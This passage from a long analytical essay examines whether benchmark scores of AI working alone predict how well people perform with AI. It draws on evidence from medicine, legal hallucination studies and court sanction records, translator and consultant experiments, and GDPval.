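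Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) studied the timing of AI advice in sleep medicine in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*. Eight sleep specialists marked brief awakenings in overnight recordings, sometimes with the AI's markings visible from the start and sometimes using them afterwards to check their own work. Checking afterwards gave more accurate counts, particularly when the specialists could see the basis for the AI's markings, but it took longer, and most of them preferred to have help from the start. The researchers measured accuracy against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI, which favours specialists who agree with the AI. With only eight participants, the study is weak evidence that checking afterwards is more accurate.

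### What HealthBench measures

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is more realistic than an exam. Each item is a conversation with a patient or a health worker, and the model under test replies to the user's last message. Another language model grades the reply against criteria that doctors wrote for that conversation, such as whether it advises emergency care when the symptoms call for it. HealthBench can therefore reward a model for asking about missing information, which MedQA cannot.

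But the rest of the conversation is fixed in advance, so the score doesn't depend on whether the patient would answer the model's question, understand the advice or remember it. In the Oxford study, the loss after a chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition was at least as large as the loss before, and grading a single reply wouldn't capture that later loss. Other impressive results for models working alone have a similar limitation. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult published cases, compared with 15.9% for doctors who reviewed most of the same cases. This comparison doesn't measure how much of that lead would remain if those doctors used the model.

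None of the trials described here tested whether HealthBench scores predict clinical results. To test this, researchers would have to give comparable clinicians several models with different scores and follow their patients. The later Penda trial used only GPT-4o, so it couldn't show whether a model with a higher score would have helped more. Simulations based on its early results suggested that detecting a modest difference in rare events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients. Comparing two good models would probably take even more, because the difference between them is likely to be smaller than the difference between having a model and having none.

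## Lawyers and invented citations

A lawyer who doubts a citation can look it up, while a doctor may have no quick way to check a chatbot's diagnosis. In American courts, lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and they sign the briefs (written arguments) they file. A language model can generate a citation with plausible party names and a page number for a decision that doesn't exist. In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Researchers soon began to measure how often AI systems make such errors, which they call hallucinations. Most of the recorded court cases involving invented citations came later, so the lawyers could have read about the problem beforehand.

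### GPT-4's bar exam result

American law graduates generally have to pass a bar exam before they can practise. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* puts the score at 75%, compared with an average of 68%.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, disputed GPT-4's ranking at the 90th percentile. Its reported score was 298 out of 400. The ranking appears to come from a chart for the February exam in Illinois, and most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July. On the July chart, the same score is at about the 68th percentile. Martínez estimated that it would be at the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and between the 45th and 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone,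 GPT-4 was at about the 15th percentile of those who passed. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 reject his conclusion.

The dispute is mostly about whom to compare GPT-4 with, and even if it were settled, a lawyer still wouldn't know how often GPT-4 invents cases. Half the marks are for multiple-choice questions, which don't require citations, and the exam covers general principles rather than the law of any one state.

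### Asking chatbots about real cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested this weakness directly in *Large Legal Fictions*. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts and asked four models more than 800,000 questions about them. The 14 kinds of question ranged from whether a case existed to what its central holding was, meaning the legal rule later courts would cite it for.

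For nine of the 14 tasks, the researchers had a recorded answer, such as the name of the judge who wrote the opinion. An answer that didn't match the record counted as a hallucination, and a refusal to answer did not. By this measure, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2, the weakest model, 88%.

The other five kinds of question had no recorded answer, so the researchers asked each question twice, with settings that let the model's answers vary. If the two answers contradicted each other, at least one had to be false. This happened for at least 63% of the questions about central holdings. The researchers treat such figures as minimums, because a model that makes the same mistake twice doesn't contradict itself. But the other answer in a contradictory pair may be true, so the share of individual answers that were false could be as low as half the reported figure.

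The 58% is not the chance that a citation in a brief is false. Dahl and colleagues chose cases at random within each court and period, which meant that many were obscure, and the models did better on famous cases and Supreme Court cases. The models also had to answer from memory, without a legal database.

The models tended to say yes when asked whether a case existed, even when it was fake, so a lawyer who asks a chatbot whether its own citation is real learns little from a yes. The models were also overconfident. Confidence was a worse guide to accuracy for GPT-4, which made the fewest errors, than for GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2.

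### Testing legal research tools

Legal publishers offered a remedy called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a database for relevant documents, then passes them to a language model along with the user's question, so the model can base its answer on the text of a decision instead of what it learned in training. LexisNexis, one of the two dominant legal research companies in the United States, advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

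Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 legal questions to three such tools, one from LexisNexis and two from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. They registered the questions in advance so they could not pick ones the tools were known to fail. People with legal training scored every answer by hand.

An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. It counted as accurate if it was correct and cited valid sources for its main claims. Refusals counted as incomplete, as did correct answers without citations.

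| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | about 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database. But their ranking depends on how one treats incomplete answers. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI look equally safe in the bottom row, yet if one excludes incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers and about 46% of Ask Practical Law AI's contained hallucinations. Length also matters, because one false statement was enough to fail an answer. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so Westlaw's had more chances to fail.

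This definition of hallucination covers much more than invented cases. In one answer, Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had held. A lawyer who only confirmed that *Robers* exists would have missed the error. Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read and understand the source to find them. LexisNexis's promise could be true in the narrow sense that its links led to real documents, even when those documents didn't support the answer.

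The researchers deliberately made the questions difficult and do not claim that lawyers would see the same error rates in everyday use. They ran the tests in the spring of 2024, and the companies have changed their tools since. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives rates of 17% to 33%, and nobody appears to have published comparable rates for the tools of 2026. The old figures show that retrieval did not eliminate these errors in 2024, but they are a poor estimate of how often a current tool fails.

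### What courts have recorded

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a database of court decisions called *AI Hallucination Cases*. He includes a decision when the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side is normally not enough, though the database has a few cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

The database grew from 129 cases in about May 2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*) to 1,545 on 4 June 2026 (TinyApps, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States (Vaquill AI, 2026). It has therefore grown by about five cases a day since June. More people may be using AI to draft filings, but courts may also be looking harder for invented citations, and Charlotin may be finding older decisions.

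The count can't show how common the problem is. It leaves out every invented citation that the court and the other side missed, and nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* attempts a rate and arrives at one documented hallucination for every 41,000 cases filed since the start of 2023, while warning about both gaps. They could change the answer a great deal. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people used AI in one case in 20 and that courts noticed one in ten of the cases with hallucinations. The rate among cases where someone used AI would then be

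41,000 / (20 × 10) = 205

or one in 205 instead of one in 41,000.

LexBlog reports that more than 60% of the American cases in the database involve people representing themselves. If that share holds for the latest count, fewer than 600 of the 1,492 American cases involve a lawyer's filing. People without legal training may find it hard to tell whether a real case supports an argument, and Dahl and colleagues had warned that the risks were highest for them.

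The database probably also overrepresents the errors that are easiest to prove. *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, a small independent analysis by Burton, found that 91% of 342 American cases up to October 2025 involved invented cases or citations. A judge's clerk can establish in minutes that a case does not exist. When a brief misdescribes a real case, the error may look like ordinary bad lawyering, and the court may have no reason to mention AI. The high share of invented cases and citations therefore doesn't show that subtler errors are rare.

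Lawyers who file false citations don't always lose the case. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they are right on the merits. The other side and the court still have to spend time looking for decisions that don't exist.

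### A brief filed in Illinois

vLex's *AI Horror Stories (And How to Avoid Your Own)* describes an Illinois appeal in which several chances to catch the errors passed. vLex sells legal research software and tells the story dramatically, but it quotes the lawyer's own explanations to the court.

The lawyer, a public defender with deadlines to meet, used AI to draft a brief that cited eight cases. By his own account, he "barely did any personal work" on it. He filed the brief without reading the cases.

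The Appellate Court of Illinois then checked the eight citations. Five of the cases did not exist. The other three were real, but the lawyer had misidentified and miscited them. None of the eight supported the argument he had cited it for. When the court called him in, he described a "perfect storm" in which he was busy and AI was a temptation.

Searching a legal database for each citation would have exposed the five invented cases and probably the faulty details of the other three. The lawyer would also have had to read those three cases to discover that they did not help his client, even with the details corrected.

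For these eight citations, *w* in the formula for team accuracy was zero. Doctors can sometimes reach the right diagnosis despite faulty advice, as in Qazi's trial, because they can also use the patient's symptoms. A lawyer's knowledge of the law gives him much less protection against an invented citation that he doesn't look up.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Invented sources also appear outside court filings. In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report on welfare that it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for 440,000 Australian dollars (about US$290,000). The report cited academic papers that did not exist and included a made-up quotation attributed to a Federal Court judgment.

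BusinessNow.mt reports that Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, found the errors by checking the citations. The department had already published the report. In October it posted a corrected version, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used tools based on GPT-4o. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, counted more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee.

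Deloitte said the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations, according to Fortune (2025). The findings may be sound, just as a lawyer can be right on the merits despite a false citation. If they did not depend on the invented sources, the references overstated the evidence, and if they did, removing the references left a gap. Like the consultants' reports in the BCG experiment, the document could look well supported even if it wasn't.

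In court, opposing lawyers have a reason to look for mistakes. A government report may have no such reader, and this one came under scrutiny because a specialist happened to check it. A difference between the number of known cases in law and in consulting would therefore reflect who checks more than how often AI invents sources in each field.

### Law students with two kinds of AI

Charlotin's database contains only cases that went wrong, so finding out whether AI helps with legal work overall requires other evidence, such as randomised trials. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), an early trial, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

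In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two newer kinds of tool in the autumn of 2024: OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, vLex's retrieval-based legal tool. The trial involved 127 students from the universities of Michigan and Minnesota, according to Law Quadrangle (2025). Each student did six tasks, such as writing an email to a client or drafting a contract. They did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, in a random arrangement.

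Both tools improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose in five of the six tasks. The statistically significant gains ranged from 50% to 130%. The tools helped most with complex tasks, such as writing a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. Schwarcz and colleagues received no money from OpenAI or vLex, though both companies gave the students free access.

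The tools differed in how much invented material ended up in the finished work. The 2025 version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that o1-preview deepened the students' analysis but led to some hallucinations, while students using Vincent produced roughly as many as students without AI. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* quotes the trial's count of 11 hallucinations for o1-preview. If every student completed both o1-preview tasks, they produced 254 pieces of work with it, or about one hallucination for every 23 pieces.

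This result supports the main prediction from the earlier tests, that retrieval reduces invented material. But the counts are too small to show whether Vincent was somewhat better or worse than no AI. vLex's own claim that Vincent hallucinates less than human researchers goes further than the trial's "roughly the same". The trial also can't show whether Vincent made fewer errors in the first place or its sources made errors easier for the students to find.

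Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, by one of the trial's researchers, argues that tests of AI alone were "the wrong benchmark" and that the right measure is how much better lawyers work with AI than without it. But an average productivity gain doesn't show how often the work contains an invented case, and one such case can do a lawyer far more harm than working slowly.

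A 2026 trial with about 100 law students offers some evidence against the worry that lawyers who rely on AI will lose the skill they need to check it. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who used AI early in an assignment did better later, even without it, though the trial also raised concerns about using AI to revise finished analysis.

### Error rates and checking

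The tests predicted the kinds of error well. Dahl and colleagues measured false statements about cases, Magesh and colleagues found real cases cited for claims they did not support, and the Illinois brief contained both invented cases and real ones that didn't support the argument. The tests' success is partly due to earlier court cases, since the New York lawyer's brief was one of the reasons for doing the tests. The number of errors that reach a court is a separate matter, because it also depends on how well people check the citations.

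Suppose that a brief has *n* citations, that the AI gets each one right with probability *a*, and that the lawyer catches a false one with probability *w* and never spoils a correct one. The chance that the filed brief contains at least one false citation is

1 − [1 − (1 − a)(1 − w)]ⁿ

The table applies this to a brief with 20 citations, using invented numbers.

| | AI right (a) | False citations caught (w) | Briefs with a false citation |
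|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker tool, no checking | 98% | 0% | 33% |
| Better tool, no checking | 99.5% | 0% | 10% |
| Weaker tool, careful checking | 98% | 95% | 2% |

The better tool makes a quarter as many errors, but the weaker tool with careful checking produces far fewer bad briefs. The formula assumes that errors are independent. In practice they may cluster, as they did in Illinois, and the same number of errors would then affect fewer briefs.

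None of the hallucination tests measured *w*, and warnings alone have not made it high enough. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that lawyers keep filing invented cases despite court orders on AI, ethics opinions and training courses. Part of the difficulty is that checking takes time. If AI cuts a two-hour task to one hour and each citation takes six minutes to check, checking ten citations uses up the hour saved. The lawyers who most need to save time, like the public defender, are also the most tempted to skip the checks.

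Some courts now try to raise *w* directly. UNC Law Library describes a change to one court's rules that requires each filing to include a statement verifying that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Researchers could test whether such a rule works by giving lawyers drafts with planted false citations and asking only some of the lawyers to sign the statement. Qazi and colleagues similarly planted errors in medical advice.

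## Comparisons across many models and many experiments

The trials with consultants, doctors and lawyers gave people one AI system or a few, so they can show whether those systems helped but are weak evidence of whether a higher-scoring model would have helped more. Some researchers have tested this by giving comparable people models of different ability. Their experiments are the best evidence that how well an AI performs alone predicts how well people work with it.

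People working with a stronger AI model should do better, unless they become less careful as the AI improves, because they start from the model's output and a stronger model produces good output more often.

### Translators and programmers with better models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text without AI and then five more, either with one of 13 randomly assigned language models or again without AI. Each text took about ten minutes without AI. Three experienced translators graded every translation on a seven-point scale, and participants earned a bonus for each text with an average grade of at least 6.

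Merali compared the models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, and fitted a straight line to its logarithm. For the grades, the simplest version of the line is

grade = −1.69 + 0.258 × log₁₀(compute)

For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the line gives a grade of 4.5, the same as translators' average without AI. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised the grade by about a quarter of a point and cut the time per text by 12.3%, or by about 9% when the analysis uses the logarithm of time. It also raised earnings per minute, which reflect both speed and quality, by 16.1%.

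Slower translators gained much more. Among those who had been slower than the median on the opening text, a tenfold increase in compute reduced the time by 21.1%. Among the faster half, the reduction was 4.9%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Training compute is an imperfect proxy for benchmark scores. Models trained with more compute usually score higher, but developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same compute. A test of translation might therefore have predicted the translators' results better than compute did. The experiment also covered only short texts, and the models' training compute varied by little more than a hundredfold.

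In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could on a website built for the study. Participants worked without AI or with one of seven models, which either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers chose models with clear gaps between their benchmark scores, from a small version of Meta's CodeLlama to GPT-4o. A model received a task's description only if the programmer typed it in.

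Programmers were more productive with models that scored higher on the benchmark, mainly because they finished tasks sooner. This was true of both the suggestions and the chat. But the productivity gains were not proportional to the differences in benchmark scores.

The researchers also measured how often programmers accepted suggestions and copied code from the chat, as signs of what they liked. These measures matched programmers' opinions of how helpful the AI was, but not necessarily their performance. A company choosing between these models would have learned more from the benchmark than from how often its programmers accepted suggestions.

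The study divided participants among seven models and a group without AI. Each group had only about 30 people, so the study is better evidence for the general trend than for the difference between any two models. The tasks were also short exercises in a single file. A high benchmark score may matter less on large projects like those in METR's trials, where the developers had knowledge that the AI lacked.

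### Where better models stopped improving the work

A second experiment weakens the case. In Merali (2025), also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks averaging 26 minutes, such as correcting a report on whether a textile company should expand to Greece. Participants worked without AI or with one of 13 models, again assigned at random. They earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if experienced people in their profession rated it at least 5 out of 7.

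On the tasks that were mainly analysis and writing, Merali also had graders mark answers that 11 models produced alone. Those grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, while the grades of people using AI did not rise.

| Average grade out of 7 | Weaker models | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 3.3 to 3.7 | 5.0 to 6.0 |
| People with AI | about 4.3 | about 4.3 |
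| Gain over people alone (3.52) | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |
| Gain over the better partner | 0.6 to 0.8 | −0.7 to −1.7 |

People working with the weaker models did better than either the people or the models would have done alone, but those working with the strongest models did much worse than the models alone and no better than people with the weaker ones. An organisation that chose a model by its score on these same tasks would not have got better work.

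The flat trend for people working with AI is based on 167 submissions. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.33 points to a rise of 0.27 for each tenfold increase in compute. The translators' rise of a quarter of a point is just inside that interval, so the two experiments' results on quality may not conflict. The 0.51-point rise for AI alone is well outside it. There were only about ten answers from each model, so the averages for individual models are rough.

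Merali suggests that people pull a strong model's answer back towards their own standard. Their edits may have made the answers worse, as may have happened at BCG, or they may have left part of the task out of their prompts. Lack of motivation is a less likely explanation, since many participants with the strongest models could have doubled their pay by submitting an answer as good as the model's. However, they could not see the grades in advance and may not have recognised how good the model's answer was.

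The results for time are weaker than they first appear. Merali reports that each year of progress in models reduced the time per task by 8%, using the equation

log T = α − 0.0069·M

where *T* is the time taken, *α* is a constant and *M* is the number of months between November 2022 and the model's release. Over 12 months, *T* falls to e^(−0.083), or 92%, of its earlier value. But Merali counted people without AI as month zero. The line could therefore slope downwards even if all 13 models were equally useful, as long as people worked faster with any of them than with none.

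Merali avoided this problem in another analysis, which covered only AI users and compared them by the compute behind their models. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 6% less time, but the standard error implies an interval from 16% less to 6% more. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly progress to compute and the rest to better methods, but this split depends on the uncertain 6% estimate.

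Merali also reports that AI raised earnings per minute, before bonuses, by 81%. That is the gain relative to a statistically adjusted baseline of $0.69. The simple averages were $0.98 without AI and $1.47 with it, an increase of 50%. Average time fell by only about 6%, which could be due to chance, but a few people finishing very quickly can raise average earnings per minute by much more than that.

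The paper forecasts that AI could raise American productivity by about 20% in a decade. This forecast starts from the 81% and assumes the yearly 8% continues. Starting from 50% instead gives about 15%.

AI helped less with tasks that required several steps in other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Total earnings rose by $0.34 a minute on these tasks, compared with $1.58 on analysis and writing. Participants had only a text chatbot with little access to tools, so the result is weak evidence about newer AI agents that can operate the software themselves.

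### Teams compared with the better partner

With the strongest models, people did better with AI than without it but worse than the AI alone, which is a common pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together.

The review found that people working with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, which is compatible with their falling 0.23 short of the better partner. If the AI was the better partner, it was roughly 0.87 standard deviations above people alone, and the team was about three-quarters of the way from the person's level to the AI's.

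MIT Sloan, where the researchers work, reports that combining people and AI was most promising on tasks where people outperformed the AI. Where the AI was better, having people make the final decision tended to make results worse. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where AI alone was right 73% of the time.

One possible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI's answer is wrong. Part of the shortfall may be statistical. If the person and the AI are about equally good, whichever scores higher in an experiment was probably a little lucky, so comparing the team with that score makes the team look worse than it is.

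The type of task mattered too. Teams often fell short on decisions but showed more promise on creative work, according to MIT Sloan (2024). Someone making a decision usually has to choose between their own answer and the AI's, while someone writing a text can combine the best parts of both. But creative work doesn't always lead to a gain over the AI. Merali's participants with the strongest models had no such gain, though they also had to write reports.

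The review covers studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library, so its experiments predate current models. *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers' 2026 review, reports a larger shortfall. A larger shortfall would be expected if AI is now more often the better partner, but the two reviews cover different tasks, which could also explain the difference.

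The score of an AI working alone is more useful for prediction when it is compared with the score of people working alone on the same task. Together, the two scores give some idea of whether a team will do better than either the person or the AI alone, but not of how large the difference will be. Teams with the same pair of scores can still perform very differently, depending on how much the person's knowledge overlaps with the AI's.

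### Evidence counted twice

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of this last problem in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In the model, a person has to answer a yes-or-no question. The person and the AI each have cues, which are separate pieces of evidence about the answer. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has.

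Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia because of a shadow on an X-ray, and an AI suggests the same diagnosis because of the same shadow. The doctor may treat their agreement as two pieces of evidence when there is only one. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

In the model, the strength of someone's evidence, τ, grows in proportion to the number of cues. A person or AI working alone is right with probability

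Φ(√(τ/2))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution that lies below *x*. If the person gives the AI's evidence full weight and ignores the overlap, the team is right with probability

Φ( (τ_H + τ_A) / √(2(τ_H + τ_A + 2λτ_A)) )

where τ_H is the strength of the person's evidence and τ_A that of the AI's. The overlap appears only in the denominator, so more overlap always lowers the team's accuracy.

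In the following example, each cue adds 0.1 to τ, and the person has ten cues and is right 76.0% of the time alone.

| AI's cues | Cues the person already has | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 58.8% | 75.2% |
| 3 | 3 | 65.1% | 74.8% |
| 7 | 0 | 72.3% | 82.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 76.0% | 79.3% |
| 10 | 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |

When the AI improves from one cue to three, all of which the person already has, its accuracy rises by about six points but the team's accuracy falls slightly. The person would do better to ignore the AI. The three AI systems with ten cues would have the same benchmark score, but the accuracy of the teams using them ranges from 76.0% to 84.1%. Teams are also more accurate with an AI that has seven cues, all new to the person, than with one that has ten cues, five of which the person already has, although a benchmark would rank the AI with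 seven cues lower.

In this model, double-counting directly lowers the person's accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points when they give the AI's evidence full weight. At a fixed overlap, improving the AI lowers the team's accuracy only while the AI's evidence is less than a third as strong as the person's. For the person in the example, that means an AI that is right less than about 66% of the time. An AI that is more accurate than the person never makes the person worse off. The model is therefore a poor explanation for cases where a strong AI does serious harm, such as the consultants' brand case, where GPT-4 did harm because its evidence was misleading.

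The rankings are more relevant to current systems, because a higher-scoring AI can be the worse partner at any level of ability if more of its evidence is old. Kong and colleagues assume that the person knows how strong the AI's evidence is, but real users often don't.

When Kong and colleagues applied the model to data from *ChatBench*, they found little overlap. They estimated λ at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller model from Meta. It was higher in mathematics, at about 0.20, than in physics or moral reasoning. People also gave the AI's evidence only about 29% of the weight it deserved. At that weight, λ would have to be above about 0.86 for the AI to make people less accurate than they were alone. The data also ruled out the assumption that people ignore overlap completely. Double-counting could still cause failures, but these data do not show it doing so. The larger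 problem in them was that people relied too little on the stronger model.

### What the AI adds to a person's decision

Overlap is hard to observe directly, since nobody can list all the cues behind a person's judgement. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure something easier to estimate. They ask how well an ideal statistician could do if she knew only the person's decision in each case, and how much better she could do if she also knew the AI's. In symbols, the added information is

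R(D, V) − R(D)

where *D* is the person's decision, *V* is the AI's prediction, and *R* is the best average result anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. If the AI only repeats what the person's decisions already reflect, the difference is zero, however accurate the AI is.

Researchers can estimate it without observing anyone using the AI. They need the correct answers, the AI's predictions and people's unaided decisions on the same cases. They train one statistical model on the decisions alone and another on the decisions and predictions together, then compare the results.

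Guo and colleagues tested the measure with 421 people who guessed the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Participants saw six facts about each house, but the researchers disguised two of them as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", which made them almost useless to a person. One AI used all six facts and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that both had nearly the same average error, 14.3% and 14.5% of the price. By one version of the measure, the AI with six facts added more than twice as much information (4.61% against 2.00%).

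The AI that ranked as the better partner on the measure reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the other AI. Accuracy could not be used to tell which was better, but the difference was very small and may be due to chance.

The advantage also seems to have depended on how the researchers presented the AI. Some participants saw a new kind of explanation that highlighted the facts that gave the AI information people lacked. In this group, the reductions were 6.94 points with the AI that used six facts and 5.31 with the other. If the groups were about equal in size, the overall averages imply reductions of about 5.9 and 6.3 points without the new explanation, so the AI with less to add did slightly better. People apparently made little use of the extra information unless the explanation highlighted it.

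Guo and colleagues also applied the measure to an existing set of 34,783 predictions by 1,088 people on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The participants stated their confidence before and after seeing an AI's advice.

| Task | Information the AI could add | Reduction in people's error | Reduction as a share of added information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 | 33% |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 | 23% |
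| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 | 12% |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 | 37% |

(Both quantities are in mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between people's stated confidence and the truth.)

The researchers conclude that the measure predicts how much people improve. People did improve most on the two tasks where the AI had most to add. But they improved more than twice as much on Cities as on Census, although the AI had less to add on Cities. The correlation across the four tasks is about 0.69, and with only four points, one that strong would arise by chance about three times in ten.

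The last column shows why a better measure of the AI's contribution is still not enough. People's improvement ranged from about an eighth of the information the AI added to more than a third. In another dataset, on spotting faked videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and people's own judgements contained about 15%. The judgements of people who had seen the AI's predictions contained only about 30%.

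### Ranking models and predicting gains

Of the four meanings of "predict", this evidence best supports the claim that AI-alone scores can rank models by their usefulness to people. The translators and programmers did better with stronger models, as did the people in *ChatBench*, who each used one of two models. But the models in all these comparisons were far apart in ability. A firm choosing between two leading models a few points apart cannot rely on these results, because differences in overlap or in how people check could easily outweigh the difference in score. Merali's later experiment shows that the ranking can fail to predict quality even when the models are far apart.

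The evidence does not show that benchmark scores can predict how large the gain will be. Programmers' gains were not proportional to benchmark scores, and the same increase in compute saved slow translators about four times as much of their time as it saved fast ones.

Benchmarks give only limited help in predicting which tasks a person and an AI will fail together. It helps to know whether the person or the AI is better alone, and perhaps also how much the AI can add. Both require data on how people do the same tasks without AI. Benchmark designers could collect people's answers to each question and publish them beside the model's, instead of a single average for each. The kind of failure still can't be predicted from these experiments, because they mostly recorded times, grades and error rates rather than the errors themselves.

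## Benchmarks built from real jobs

Since 2025, several companies and universities have built benchmarks from the work of bankers, lawyers, engineers and other professionals. If artificial questions were the main reason benchmarks predict team results badly, these tests should predict them better. They expose weaknesses that exams miss, but nearly all of them still score the AI working alone.

### How GDPval works

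OpenAI released GDPval, named after gross domestic product, in September 2025. Its tasks come from 44 mostly computer-based occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Each task includes a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or document. Other experts reviewed each task about five times, and the writers revised it. The full set has 1,320 tasks. The main results come from the 220 that OpenAI published, which would take a professional almost seven hours each on average.

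Experts in the same occupation graded the AI's work by ranking two or more unlabelled deliverables, with the request and files in front of them. Each comparison took over an hour. The experts could sometimes guess which deliverables came from an AI, because OpenAI's models used many dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally included its own name. Two experts agreed 71% of the time.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The professionals therefore still won most of them, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. Claude did particularly well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy.

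GDPval excludes work that depends on talking to other people, on unwritten knowledge or on a company's own software. Its prompts also contain all the context the model needs. When GDPval's researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) examined GDPval and two other benchmarks and found that all three evaluate only part of the work product the task requires.

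### The review-and-repair estimate

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time experts could save by having a model try each task first. In the simplest version, the expert reviews the output once and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − p)·H

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the time to review its output, *H* is the time a person needs to do the task, and *p* is the share of the model's outputs that experts rated better than the professional's. On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a *p* of 0.39, so the expected time is

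4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

This saves 44 minutes, or 11%. The model saves time only if *p* exceeds (M + R)/H, which is about 0.28 here. GPT-4o, with a *p* of 0.125, would have made the work about 15% slower. Margondai and colleagues object that ratios such as *H*/*M*, which makes GPT-5 look 90 times as fast as a person, leave out the human work of specifying the task and checking the result.

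If the expert keeps asking GPT-5 for new versions until one is good enough, the estimated saving rises to 28%. This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same 39% chance of success. But if GPT-5 always succeeds on 39% of tasks and always fails on the rest, asking again only adds review time. The researchers say the estimate could also be too low, because experts may improve their prompts and review later versions faster.

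The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every output that isn't good enough. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches a share *d* of those outputs, lets the others through and never rejects a good one. The expected time is then M + R + (1 − p)·d·H, and the share of finished work that isn't good enough is (1 − p)(1 − d). Here *d* corresponds to *w* in the formula for team accuracy. The table uses the figures for GPT-5.

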